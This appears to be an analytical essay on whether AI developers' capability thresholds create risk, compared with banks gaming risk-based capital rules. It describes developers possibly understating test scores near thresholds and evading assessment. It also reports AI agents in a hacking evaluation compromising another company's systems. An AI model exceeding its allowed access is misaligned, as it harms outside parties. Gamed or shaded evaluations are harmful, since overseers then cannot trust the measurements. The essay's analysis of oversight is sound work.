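# Can capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks create the risk they are meant to control?

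## What are capability thresholds, and what would it mean for them to create risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies called frontier safety frameworks. These describe how a company tests its models for severe dangers, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds one. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model, such as filters, access limits and security controls. Below the threshold, the company keeps its ordinary precautions.

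Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the framework paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

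Thresholds are attractive because they postpone the burden of strong safeguards until a model is dangerous enough to need them. But safety then depends heavily on how well the model's capabilities are measured, and the developer usually does the measuring.

### One decision, from threat model to release

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed above the highest threshold for cyber operations in its safety framework.

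A capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with an AI system and how. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves these accounts. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It fully tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure goes on a research list and gets no threshold of its own.

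OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cyber operations, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

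Developers then use evaluations, which are tests and expert assessments, to determine whether a model has the ability in question. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold, and slower "deep dives" with outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

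How strong a model looks in tests depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. A model that refuses to answer, or that lacks the right software tools, will look weaker than it is. OpenAI's policy is therefore to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). It still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do when others use it.

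Someone then has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold, because no score can settle it. The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's announcement describes a browser, an operating system and a set of flaws in one JavaScript engine. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In general, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may supply evidence and opinions, but the framework gives them no vote.

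According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools after its August judgement. It estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. On the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

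Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and how it applied this step is harder to follow from outside. OpenAI held back some training and raised its requirements, but it continued smaller-scale work. Its announcements describe many particular safeguards but set out no general Critical standard, though the company may well have one internally. In 2025, it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. In August 2026, with Astra possibly there already, it said that it would revise the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards in research, internal use and release, but the latest published text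 of the framework itself still appears to be version 2, from April 2025.

### The current thresholds of three developers

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, published on 17 April. The table shows their thresholds, paraphrased, alongside OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
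|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making known types of weapon; a second threshold for replacing the scarce experts that novel weapons require | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale; a lower level for significant harm |
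| Cyber operations | None in its threshold table | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: as described for Astra | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; a higher level for fully automating any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at similar cost |

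AI companies define their capability thresholds differently. OpenAI compares a model's help with biology to that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's requires a forecast of how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

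Thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy in February, which it attributed to a collective action problem among developers, and has since revised its threshold for automated research twice. The threshold is based on the pace of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. In July the company decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That reading is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and the company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, Anthropic is deciding how to interpret a threshold that applies to itself.

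At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The policy requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. Google DeepMind assigns its release decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin.

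Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, so that a model triggers an alert before it becomes dangerous. Staff then assess how close the model is to the critical level. If they find it still distant and the risk acceptable, their response may include resetting the alert threshold. A reset could correct a threshold that was too sensitive, but staff could also make one because they were tired of the alerts.

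### What the law requires

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws that followed. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Its signatories write a safety and security framework with risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk, share the framework with the EU's AI Office, and submit a report on each covered model.

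In all three cases, the developer still writes the threshold. The law makes it public and creates some liability for breaking commitments. A developer's legal documents can also differ from its voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, contains risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents.

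### The banking parallel

Banks have worked under a comparable arrangement since the 1990s. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Its capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount, and they require more for riskier assets by means of a risk weight, the percentage of an asset's value that counts in the calculation. Take a loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% and a capital requirement of 8%:

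required capital = 100 × 50% × 8% = 4

The bank may borrow the other 96. If the risk weight falls to 25%, the required capital falls from 4 to 2, even though the borrower has not changed. The bank can now support two such loans with the capital that used to support one, but a loss of 3, which the original 4 would have absorbed, is more than the new 2 can cover.

Under the simpler method, the regulator prescribes the risk weight. Under the other, the bank uses an internal model, which is its own statistical model, approved by its supervisor. The model's output helps set the required capital. For a loan, the model estimates quantities such as the probability that the borrower will default, and a regulatory formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. For a portfolio of traded assets, the classic output is Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that the bank expects the portfolio not to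 exceed, with a set probability, over a set period. A one-day VaR of 10 million at 99% means that the bank expects to lose more than 10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

Capability thresholds resemble bank capital requirements in that the regulated party takes the measurement that determines what it must do. After a higher reading, a bank must hold more capital, and an AI developer must give up computing power, accept delays and restrict its product.

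The banking evidence carries over to AI only in part. A supervisor must approve a bank's internal model before the bank can use it to calculate required capital, and no public authority approves a developer's evaluations in the same way. Banks estimate risk, while capability thresholds mostly track ability, which is only one component of risk. The incentives also differ. Required capital rises and falls in proportion to the risk weight, so a bank benefits from understating any estimate. A developer benefits greatly from a lower score if the model would otherwise land just over a threshold, but gains nothing if the model is far above or below it. Understated scores in AI would therefore be most likely near the threshold.

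### Exogenous and endogenous risk

Exogenous risk comes from shocks that the people in a system cannot influence, such as an earthquake that ruins houses on which lenders hold mortgages. Endogenous risk is risk that people in the system create or amplify through their reactions, including their reactions to risk measures and rules. If many lenders see the same warning and sell the same assets at once, their selling pushes the price down. Economists have worked out in some detail how a rule based on measured risk can intensify such reactions.

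Endogenous risk here means the danger that arises because developers, and others who rely on their tests, respond to the threshold. They might, for example, release a model they would otherwise have held back, or neglect a hazard that the tests do not cover. Developers build the models and so in one sense produce all of the danger, but that sense is too broad to be useful. It includes dangers that would exist with or without a framework, such as a model's raw ability to find software flaws.

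### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who say that thresholds create risk may mean that thresholds distort measurement, that they change behaviour, or that they leave actual risk higher than it would be without them. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but none of the claims establishes the others.

The first possibility is distortion, in which perceived risk, as reported by the measurement, drifts away from actual risk because something now depends on the result. Evidence of distortion would be a pattern in the errors, since errors that scatter evenly in both directions are noise. A test that misses a dangerous ability is not enough, because the science is young and honest tests miss things. If two banks lend to the same firm, for example, the pattern would be that the bank with more to gain from a low estimate reliably reports a lower chance of default.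 The equivalent for AI is to compare a developer's measurement of its model with a measurement of the same model by someone who has equal access and no stake in the answer. Other evidence would be a change in a developer's methods just as scores begin to carry consequences, or a suspicious number of results just under the threshold.

Thresholds are meant to change developers' behaviour, and OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra followed directly from its August judgement. The concern is that they may also prompt responses nobody intended, such as training away only the skills that the test covers, cutting a large upgrade into pieces too small to trigger a new assessment, or moving staff from untested dangers to tested ones. Evidence for this has to link the response to the threshold and rule out other causes, which can be difficult. For example, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks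 that summer after a separate incident in which AI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cites both the incident and the preliminary findings on Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the whole pause can't be attributed to the threshold. Comparing developers has a similar problem, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its table and the other two companies have one, but the three also differ in many other ways.

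The claim about actual risk is the hardest to establish, because it depends on a comparison with a world that nobody observes. Showing that the tests are badly distorted is not enough, as an invented example illustrates. A developer has ten models, all of them dangerous. Without a threshold, it is unsure about each and takes moderate precautions with all ten, which leaves an expected harm of 0.6 per model, or 6 in total. With a threshold, every model that the tests catch gets strong safeguards, and its expected harm falls to 0.2. If the tests are so distorted that they catch only three, and the developer keeps its moderate precautions on the other seven, the total is 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.6 = 4.8, which is still lower than without the threshold.

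Suppose instead that the developer takes a pass as permission to drop its precautions, so that each missed model carries an expected harm of 1. The total becomes 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 1 = 7.6, and the threshold has made things worse. With these numbers, the break-even point is when the tests catch five models out of ten. Distortion causes harm in this example because the developer drops its precautions after a pass. It therefore matters that under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of its levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". The company's other safety practices still apply to such a model, and how much harm they prevent is an empirical question. A threshold could also raise total risk without distortion, for example if an accurate biology test drew enough attention away from a danger that nobody was testing for.

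The fair baseline for comparison is also a fixed one: the same developers, facing the same competitors, but deciding on each release case by case without a stated threshold. Any threshold will look bad next to an ideal regulator with perfect tests, but that comparison cannot show that the threshold created the risk. For banks, researchers can at least compare losses and failures under internal models with those under prescribed risk weights. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so the evidence has to come from incidents, near misses, and the safeguards that developers kept or dropped on models that tested below the threshold.

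## How can a rule based on measured risk make a system riskier?

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) explains the idea using London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000. Within moments, it swayed from side to side so violently that some people clung to the rails. It then closed for more than 18 months.

A person walking takes about two steps a second, pushing slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so each left-right cycle takes about a second. Engineers later found that sideways vibration at this rhythm set off the wobble. When people walk independently, their pushes mostly cancel out, and the chance that a thousand of them will fall into step is negligible. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone on it shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. Together they push the bridge further, which makes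 them adjust harder, and the wobble grows long after the gust has passed. Danielsson and Shin conclude that the chance of people walking in step on a crowded bridge is close to one.

Each walker reacted sensibly, and a smaller crowd could have reacted the same way without trouble. In tests after the closure, the engineering firm Arup found that the bridge's movement increased only slightly as the crowd grew to 156 people, then increased sharply when ten more joined, so a trial with 150 people would have given little warning.

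Danielsson and Shin argue that markets are more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do, than roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel. Conventional risk management treats them like roulette. In ordinary times the difference hardly matters, because traders hold different positions and their actions roughly cancel out, like the steps of the people on the bridge. It matters when many traders act alike, which a common risk limit can cause them to do.

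### Five funds with the same limit

Suppose that five funds each hold 100 million of the same asset, and that each must keep its one-day VaR at 99% to no more than 2.33 million. If daily returns follow a bell curve, then

VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position

where volatility is the typical size of a daily price move. At a volatility of 1%, every fund is exactly at its limit.

Bad news from outside now doubles volatility to 2%. Each fund's VaR rises to 4.66 million, so each has to halve its position, and together they sell 250 million. If the price falls by 1% for every 25 million sold, it falls by 10%, and each fund's remaining 50 million is worth 45 million.

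This fall then enters the funds' risk models. A popular method of updating volatility takes a weighted average of the old variance (volatility squared) and the square of the latest price move. With weights of 94% and 6%, and both moves in per cent:

new variance = 0.94 × 2² + 0.06 × 10² = 9.76

The square root gives an estimated volatility of about 3.1%, so the limit now allows a position of only 32 million. Each fund sells another 13 million, and the price drops by a further 2.6%. With these numbers, the selling stops there. The price has fallen by about 12%, and the funds hold less than a third of what they started with, although the original news alone would have required them only to halve their positions.

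If only one fund had been subject to the limit, it would have sold 50 million and the price would have fallen by 2%. A move of that size is typical when volatility is 2%, so the estimate would not have changed and no second round of sales would have followed. How far the selling goes also depends on how strongly sales move the price and on whether anyone with spare money is free to buy.

Something like this seems to have happened in 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2000) reports that the volatility measure for some assets jumped from 16 to 40, which put many institutions over their limits, and they fled from volatile assets to stable ones. That October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, then recovered to 119 by the New York close. Danielsson and Shin attribute much of the fall to traders who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets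 and were all trying to close those positions at once. These episodes fit the theory, but they can't show how much of the selling came from VaR limits, because lenders were also demanding more collateral and many traders had standing orders to sell if prices fell.

### Why risk looks lowest while it is building up

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes the problem as a dual role of prices. A price indicates what an asset is worth, but it also determines how much an institution under a risk limit may hold. This forces institutions to sell in a crisis and lets them buy in a boom, which is when the danger accumulates.

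In their model, each institution takes on assets until its VaR equals its capital. If VaR is expressed as a share of assets, this means that

assets ÷ capital = 1 ÷ VaR

A bank with capital of 10 can therefore hold assets of 100 when VaR is 10%. If a few quiet years bring VaR down to 5%, the same capital supports assets of 200. Banks in this position buy more assets and push prices up, which adds to their capital and makes the market look even healthier.

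Then prices fall by 4%, and the bank loses 8 of its 10 in capital. If VaR also goes back to 10%, the bank is allowed to hold only 20 in assets, so it must sell about 90% of its assets. If it had stayed at 100, the same fall would have cost it 4 and it would have had to sell less than 40%, so the bank was most fragile when its measured risk was lowest.

Danielsson (2022) generalizes the point in a short essay, *Perceived and actual risk*. Risk models rely on recent prices, so perceived risk falls as a bubble grows and rises sharply after it bursts. Actual risk grows with the bubble and falls as it deflates. Models therefore underestimate risk before a crisis and overestimate it afterwards. Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, had similarly suggested in 2000 that people think of risk "as increasing during upswings, as financial imbalances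 build up". Danielsson illustrates his claim with an invented bubble. Because nobody can observe actual risk directly, the claim has to rest on an argument about mechanism more than on a measured correlation.

This can happen even when nobody cheats. In the model of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, institutions have correct beliefs about volatility and still make crashes worse. An accurate estimate of tomorrow's volatility does not show how many others will have to sell if prices drop. Banks that deliberately understate their risk create a separate problem.

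The model's simulated prices rise further and then crash harder than those in a comparison market, but the comparison market leaves out these institutions entirely instead of letting them trade without a limit. The simulation therefore supports the claim that institutions under risk limits can amplify a crash, but it can't show how much the limit itself contributes. The institutions in the model also absorb shocks while they have plenty of capital, and volatility is then lower than it would be without them.

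### The warning about Basel II

Daníelsson, Embrechts and five colleagues had addressed that comparison a decade earlier, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, was planning the Basel II rules. These would let banks use internal models for loans, as they already could for traded assets. The committee asked for comments, and the group's reply, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), warned that VaR rules could "induce crashes when they would not otherwise occur".

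They argue that a VaR limit does harm by removing differences between institutions, even if it makes each one safer when considered alone. Institutions differ in their appetite for risk, and without a common rule, the bolder ones buy what the cautious ones sell. A VaR limit restricts the bolder institutions most. When prices fall and cautious banks have to sell, the bolder ones may already be at their limits and unable to buy, and in the worst case the market stops working.

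The evidence for the warning came from simulated economies with and without VaR limits, not from real bank data. The researchers said they were not arguing against regulation as such, and they welcomed the idea of matching capital more closely to risk. *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* (Daníelsson, 2003) describes one of the models behind the warning more fully. In that model, sufficiently strict limits can reduce or even eliminate the systemic risk that comes from excessive risk-taking, but they also lower prices, raise volatility and sometimes leave sellers without buyers. Whether the system ends up safer depends on which effect is larger, and a theoretical model cannot settle that for real markets.

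The response also predicted that capital requirements based on measured risk would lead banks to lend too much at the top of a boom and too little in a recession. Researchers could later test this prediction.

### Required capital in a recession

More borrowers default in a recession, so a bank's estimates of the probability of default go up. Under an internal model, a higher estimate means a higher risk weight, and the bank needs more capital for loans it has already made. The earlier loan of 100 needed capital of 4 at a risk weight of 50%. If a recession raises the risk weight to 75%, the same loan needs 6. A bank with capital of 4 can then support loans of only about 67. If it has also lost 1 on bad loans, its remaining capital of 3 can support loans of only 50.

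The bank could raise new capital from shareholders, but that is hardest and most expensive in a crisis, so it may cut lending instead. If many banks do this at once, firms lose credit and the recession deepens. Economists call a rule with this effect procyclical. When the supervisor sets a fixed risk weight, losses still reduce the bank's capital, but the requirement does not change.

The effect on capital requirements could be large. *Cyclical implications of minimum capital requirements* (Heid, 2005) reports a simulation by the economists Anil Kashyap and Jeremy Stein in which required capital for an average portfolio would have risen by 30% to 45% between 1998 and 2002. Such simulations hold the portfolio constant, so they cannot show how banks would have responded.

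To find out, one needs to compare two similar loans in the same recession, one whose capital requirement rises and one whose requirement stays fixed. Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016), in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, found a natural experiment in Germany that allowed this comparison. Basel II took effect there in 2007, and banks that opted for internal models switched over one loan portfolio at a time. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, these banks were using internal models for some portfolios and fixed risk weights for others. They had agreed the order of the switch with the regulator years before, so they could not change it in response to the crisis.

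German firms often borrow from several banks, so the same firm could have one loan under an internal model and another, from a different bank, under a fixed risk weight. Comparing the two loans controls for differences between firms, such as changes in their demand for credit. The researchers also compared both kinds of loan within the same bank, which controls for differences in how badly the crisis hit each bank.

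The study found that capital requirements for loans under internal models rose by about half a percentage point of the loan amount. Banks also cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed risk weights. *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013), an earlier version of the study, covers 182,966 loans by 1,825 banks. Only 41 of those banks used internal models, but they made about half the loans. The average estimated probability of default rose from 4.1% to 7.8%. The average loan shrank by almost 4%, so the additional cut under internal models was more than half as large as the average decline.

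Firms could not easily make up for the cuts by borrowing elsewhere. In the earlier version, total borrowing fell by 5% to 10% more for firms with only model-based loans than for firms with only fixed-weight loans.

This is strong evidence that the rule changed what banks did, but weaker evidence that it made the financial system riskier. A bank that lends less in a recession may be more likely to survive it. The researchers measured the cost to borrowers, but say they cannot judge the effect on banks' long-term safety.

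### Would banks have pulled back anyway?

Defenders of risk-based rules reply that banks pull back in a crisis whether or not they are regulated. Crockett said in 2003 that procyclical behaviour was "endemic to financial systems", and critics of the rules concede much of this. Danielsson wrote in 2000 that most banks would rationally reduce their exposure after a shock whatever the rules were, and that similar incentives and models could be enough to start a spiral. Danielsson and colleagues add that even under better capital rules, banks would use VaR-type formulas to allocate capital to traders, and lenders would ask for more collateral in a downturn.

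The stock market crash of October 1987 supports the reply. Many funds were using portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell in order to cap losses. Danielsson and Shin say formal programmes held around $100 billion, or 3% of the market. In the three trading days before the crash, share prices fell by about 10%. Under the strategy, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only $4 billion, so a large backlog was waiting when the market opened on Monday 19 October. Economists still disagree about what caused the crash, but the funds had adopted the selling rule themselves, without any regulator requiring the sales.

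The German study, however, largely rules out this objection for bank lending. If pressure from markets or creditors explained the cuts, a bank should have cut its model-based and fixed-weight loans equally, but it cut the model-based loans more. The rule therefore added to the cuts banks would have made anyway. No equally clean test exists for VaR limits in trading, where the case rests more on theory and on episodes such as 1998.

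Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thought herding was unlikely because the Fed's examiners had seen banks build their VaR models in very different ways, and because banks also differed in their customers and their appetite for risk. A study of six American banks supports his view, as it found an average correlation of only 12% between their daily trading revenues. Daníelsson replied that averages are uninformative here because behaviour converges in a crisis. He has a point, since the people on the Millennium Bridge were also walking at random until it moved. But his reply also makes the theory harder to test, because almost no evidence from normal times could count against it.

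The most substantial reply is that banks usually hold more capital than the minimum, so when the requirement rises, a bank can use up some of this buffer instead of cutting its lending. A bank with capital of 7 can absorb a rise in the minimum from 4 to 6, though its buffer shrinks from 3 to 1. In Heid's model of the economy, buffers make banks' actual capital ratios swing roughly half as much as the minimum. Before Basel II took effect, he predicted that the effects on the wider economy would be moderate. But Behn and colleagues cite his later paper, from 2007, as showing that procyclical requirements can significantly affect lending even by banks that are not short of capital.

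Later evidence suggests that Heid was right about how buffers work but that some banks' buffers were too small. In Germany, banks with capital ratios below the median cut their model-based loans by 2.9% more than the others. In *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation*, Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across the euro area in the first months of the Covid pandemic. They compared banks that all used internal models but differed in how far their capital exceeded the requirement. To keep government support from distorting the results, they looked only at very large loans, which governments rarely guaranteed. Banks closer to the minimum cut lending more sharply, and this affected the real economy. Better judgement about borrowers does not seem to explain the difference, because the two groups' borrowers had been performing equally well before the pandemic.

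The study also found that when conditions worsened, lending fell most at banks whose earlier model estimates of downturn losses had not been conservative enough. Supervisors could have identified these banks in advance.

Buffers help only if banks can use them. Danielsson and colleagues borrow the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds a single taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require one taxi to be at the stand at all times.

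### What the mechanism needs

Danielsson and Shin write that endogenous risk arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

For the rule to add risk in this way, many of those under it must have risk measures that move together. Their models need not be identical, as long as the same event pushes most of the measures in the same direction. In the fund example, one fund under the limit caused no second round of selling, but five did.

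For a rule to add risk in this way, crossing the line must also have a binding consequence that takes effect before people can find another way out. British life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the stock market. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks, and in 2002 the regulator relaxed it to prevent forced sales. The insurers still had the same losses, but the test no longer forced them to sell. A large capital buffer has a similar effect, because a bank far above its minimum doesn't have to do anything when the minimum rises.

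Finally, the reactions must add to the danger that the rule measures. When funds respond to high volatility by selling, they create more volatility, and banks that respond to expected defaults by withdrawing credit can push more firms into default. People who take umbrellas when rain is forecast also all respond to the same forecast, but they don't make rain any more likely.

For capability thresholds, feedback is the most doubtful of these conditions. Restricting a model after a high test result does not make the model more capable. If a feedback loop exists, it probably starts when a low result allows a developer to release a model, and competitors and users respond to the release.

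## Did banks understate risk when their own models set their capital?

A risk limit can amplify a crash even when every bank measures its risk honestly, but banks with internal models also had a reason to understate their risk, because a lower estimate reduced their capital requirement. *Risk Management and Regulation in Incomplete Markets* (Danielsson, Jorgensen and de Vries, 2000), written before Basel II existed, models a bank whose directors pay for a good risk-measurement system because it helps them control their own staff. Once a supervisor uses the same system to restrict the bank, the directors have less reason to want good measurement and may prefer a worse system. The paper also mentions anecdotes about banks that ran two systems, an elaborate one for their own use and a scaled-down one for reporting.

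Basel II provided better evidence than anecdotes, which can't show how common this was. For several years after it was introduced, some banks' estimates of a borrower's risk affected how much capital they had to hold, while other banks' estimates for the same borrower did not.

### How one estimate moves required capital

Under the Basel Committee's rules, the capital requirement for a company loan depends on up to four inputs. The probability of default is the chance the borrower will fail to pay within a year. Loss given default is the share of the debt the bank would lose after selling any collateral. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe when it defaults, which can be more than it owes today if it has an unused credit line. The fourth input is the time left until the loan is due. In the foundation version of the internal-model approach, the bank estimates only the probability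 of default and uses standard values for the rest. In the advanced version, it estimates all four.

The formula converts the bank's estimate into a much higher default probability, for a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. It then subtracts the ordinary probability, because banks are supposed to cover average losses out of interest and provisions. Finally, it multiplies the result by the loss given default and adjusts for the length of the loan. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a set of tables attached to the Basel II rules, gives results for loans with 2.5 years to run. For a corporate loan of 100 with a loss given default of 45%, the steps are:

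| Estimated probability of default | Probability in the bad year | Unexpected loss | Required capital, after the maturity adjustment | Risk weight (capital ÷ 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | (14.0 − 1.0) × 45% = 5.9 | 7.4 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | (9.8 − 0.5) × 45% = 4.2 | 5.6 | 70% |

Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by about a quarter, or about 180 million on a portfolio of 10 billion. The risk weight is also most sensitive to changes in the estimate when the estimate is low. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% reduces the risk weight by 23 points, but lowering it from 5.5% to 5% reduces the risk weight by only about 5.

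A supervisor would struggle to tell a true default probability of 0.5% from one of 1% using one year of defaults. Among a thousand firms, about five should default in a year at the lower probability and about ten at the higher, so eight defaults would be unremarkable in either case. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so even a surprisingly high number may only mean that the economy was bad.

### The same firm at two banks

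In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) returned to Germany's gradual switch to internal models, which had also supplied the evidence on lending after Lehman's failure. This time they examined banks' risk estimates from 2008 to 2012.

They again compared loans to the same firm from two banks, one with an approved model for the loan and one using a fixed risk weight while it waited for approval. Both banks had to report a probability of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The two banks were estimating the same event, because a default on one loan normally puts the borrower in default on its others.

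Banks' estimates of a firm's default probability were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates affected required capital than when they did not, for the same firm in the same year. Correcting the median estimate of 0.38% for this gap would raise the required capital from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

Actual defaults suggest that excessive pessimism among the banks still waiting for approval does not explain this gap. In every year of the study, more of the model-based loans defaulted than the banks had estimated. Their average estimate was 1.8%, while the yearly default rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For the loans with fixed risk weights, the estimates matched defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

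The largest errors were in the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of model-based loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. An unsecured loan of 100 needed capital of 1.9 at the reported probability, but would have needed 6.1 at the actual default rate. Some of this gap would appear even if banks had estimated risk honestly, because estimates that are too low by chance tend to fall in the lowest group. For the same reason, the highest group should contain estimates that are too high, but defaults there were still about 1.2 times the reported level. Behn and colleagues calculate that capital requirements for the unsecured part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if banks had used actual default rates. The safest-looking quarter accounted for €24.4 billion of this.

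### Honest error or gaming?

Poor modelling skill does not explain the pattern well. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at ranking borrowers by default risk, but their estimates of that risk were too low overall.

Banks with more to gain from understating risk also understated it more. Among banks whose estimates set their capital requirements, those with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same firm in the same year. The best-capitalized banks showed no understatement. Banks that earned most of their income from lending, and so had more to gain from lower capital requirements on loans, also reported lower estimates than banks with large investment-banking businesses.

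Interest rates suggest the banks knew about the risk. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on model-based loans and 7.9% on loans with fixed risk weights, and the difference persisted for loans to the same firm. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because the German credit register does not record interest rates and the researchers had to infer them from firms' accounts for a much smaller sample. Rates also depend on things other than risk, such as a borrower's bargaining power. Still, if the banks had believed these borrowers were safer, they would have had little reason to charge them more.

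Banks understated risk mainly on new loans. On model-based loans granted in the year after the reform, they underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than on those granted in the year before it. Loans with fixed risk weights showed no such difference. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the estimate for that borrower did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates. The new rules gave banks a reason to leave out bad news, and loan officers may have done so with information that does not appear in a firm's accounts, such as doubts about its managers.

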